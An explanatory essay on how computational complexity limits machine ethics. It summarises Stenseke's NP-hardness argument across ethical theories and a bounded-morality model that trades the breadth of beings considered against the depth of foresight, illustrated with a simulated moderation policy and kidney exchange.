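A calculation that is possible in principle can still take far too long. *On the computational complexity of ethics* (Stenseke, 2024) examines how the computation required by different ethical theories grows with the size of the problem. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of its size n, such as n² or n³.

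The simplest consequentialist problem is to choose the action with the best outcome when the value of each outcome is already given. This is easy for a machine, which can check each action once and keep the best. Doubling the number of actions about doubles the time it takes.

The problem becomes much harder if the machine can combine actions and the value of each depends on the others. Suppose a charity must choose which of 30 projects to fund. A well and a clinic may be worth more together than separately, while two clinics in one village may be worth less. There are more than a billion combinations. A computer checking a billion per second would finish in about a second, but with 60 projects it would need about 37 years. Stenseke, whose example is choosing ingredients for a salad, shows that finding the best combination is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give a fast method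 for a huge class of other problems for which nobody has found one.

Stenseke finds difficulties in all three of the main families of theories:

| Theory | What the machine has to do | Sources of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Predict outcomes and find the best | Combinations of actions, uncertain causes, and surroundings that change or are only partly visible |
| Deontology | Apply general rules and justify them | Other people's responses, and logical questions that are slow or impossible to settle |
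| Virtue ethics | Learn good dispositions | The examples and training time needed |

Stenseke denies that following rules generally takes less computation than predicting consequences. A law can be short because courts interpret it. If a machine has to justify its rule by what would happen if others followed it too, it has to predict how they would respond, which can be as hard as a consequentialist's calculation. A machine can save time by storing rules that worked well in the past, but it may then miss a better action that a new calculation would have found.

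Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This conclusion depends on the machine having to find the best answer in every case, even the hardest. It also depends on the assumption that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

Kidney exchange shows how much the first requirement matters. Finding the largest set of swaps is NP-hard when hospitals limit how many pairs can take part in each one. David Abraham, Avrim Blum and Tuomas Sandholm proved this in 2007, but they also built an algorithm that found the best set in simulated pools of 10,000 patients. When no such algorithm works for a problem, designers can accept an answer that is close to the best. Stenseke notes that somebody then has to decide how close is close enough. A guarantee of at least half the maximum may not reassure anyone if the machine's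 plan saves 50 lives when the best plan would save 100.

### How many beings, and how far ahead

A machine with limited time also has to decide what to leave out. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, describe this as a trade-off between breadth and depth. Breadth, b, is the number of beings or groups that the machine considers separately, plus the number of direct influences between them. Depth, H, is the number of steps into the future that it follows. They assume this cost:

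cost = αb + βbHᵖ

The first term is the work needed to describe everyone, and the second is the work needed to predict what happens to them. α and β depend on the computer, and p, which is at least 1, measures how quickly the work grows with depth. Suppose α, β and p are all 1 and the machine can do at most 1,000 units of work. It can then look 99 steps ahead with a breadth of 10, 9 steps with a breadth of 100, and 1 step with a breadth of 500.

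Breadth can grow faster than the number of beings. Ten people who all affect one another have 45 links between them, for a breadth of 55. Twenty such people have 190 links, for a breadth of 210, so doubling the group almost quadruples the breadth.

Kanwal and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a simulated social network of two extremists, two moderates and a connector who links them. A moderator can sanction either the extremists alone or both the extremists and the connector. Sanctions reduce polarisation at first but cause resentment that fades slowly. The table gives each policy's score, and less negative scores are better.

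| Steps considered | Sanction extremists only | Sanction connector too | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 | Connector too |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 | Extremists only |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 | Extremists only |

A machine that looks only two steps ahead chooses the wrong policy because it misses the backlash. A machine with too little breadth, such as one that treats the extremists and the connector as one group, also chooses the wrong policy. It has to sanction all of them or none, so it can't choose the best policy however far ahead it looks.

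The trade-off depends on the machine working through the future one step at a time, which isn't always necessary. A formula for compound interest gives the balance after 100 years without calculating the balance for each year before it, and a similar shortcut would let a machine increase depth with little extra computation. The model also avoids the problem of infinite futures by discounting the future, which gives up equal treatment.

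Kanwal and colleagues use the model to reinterpret ethical theories as ways of using limited effort. Utilitarians consider many beings in moderate depth, while contractualists, who ask whether each person could reasonably object, consider a few people in great depth. Deontologists save effort by ruling out some actions at the start, and virtue ethicists rely on habits they have learned. Kanwal and colleagues call these descriptions caricatures. They suggest that people who share the same values may disagree because they have simplified a problem differently.

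This could explain a dispute about climate policy in which one person thinks mostly about distant countries and another about distant centuries, but it doesn't explain the dispute about Transplant. That case involves six patients and a doctor, everyone knows what will happen to them, and a computer could list every outcome instantly. People who have considered every outcome still disagree about whether the doctor may operate.
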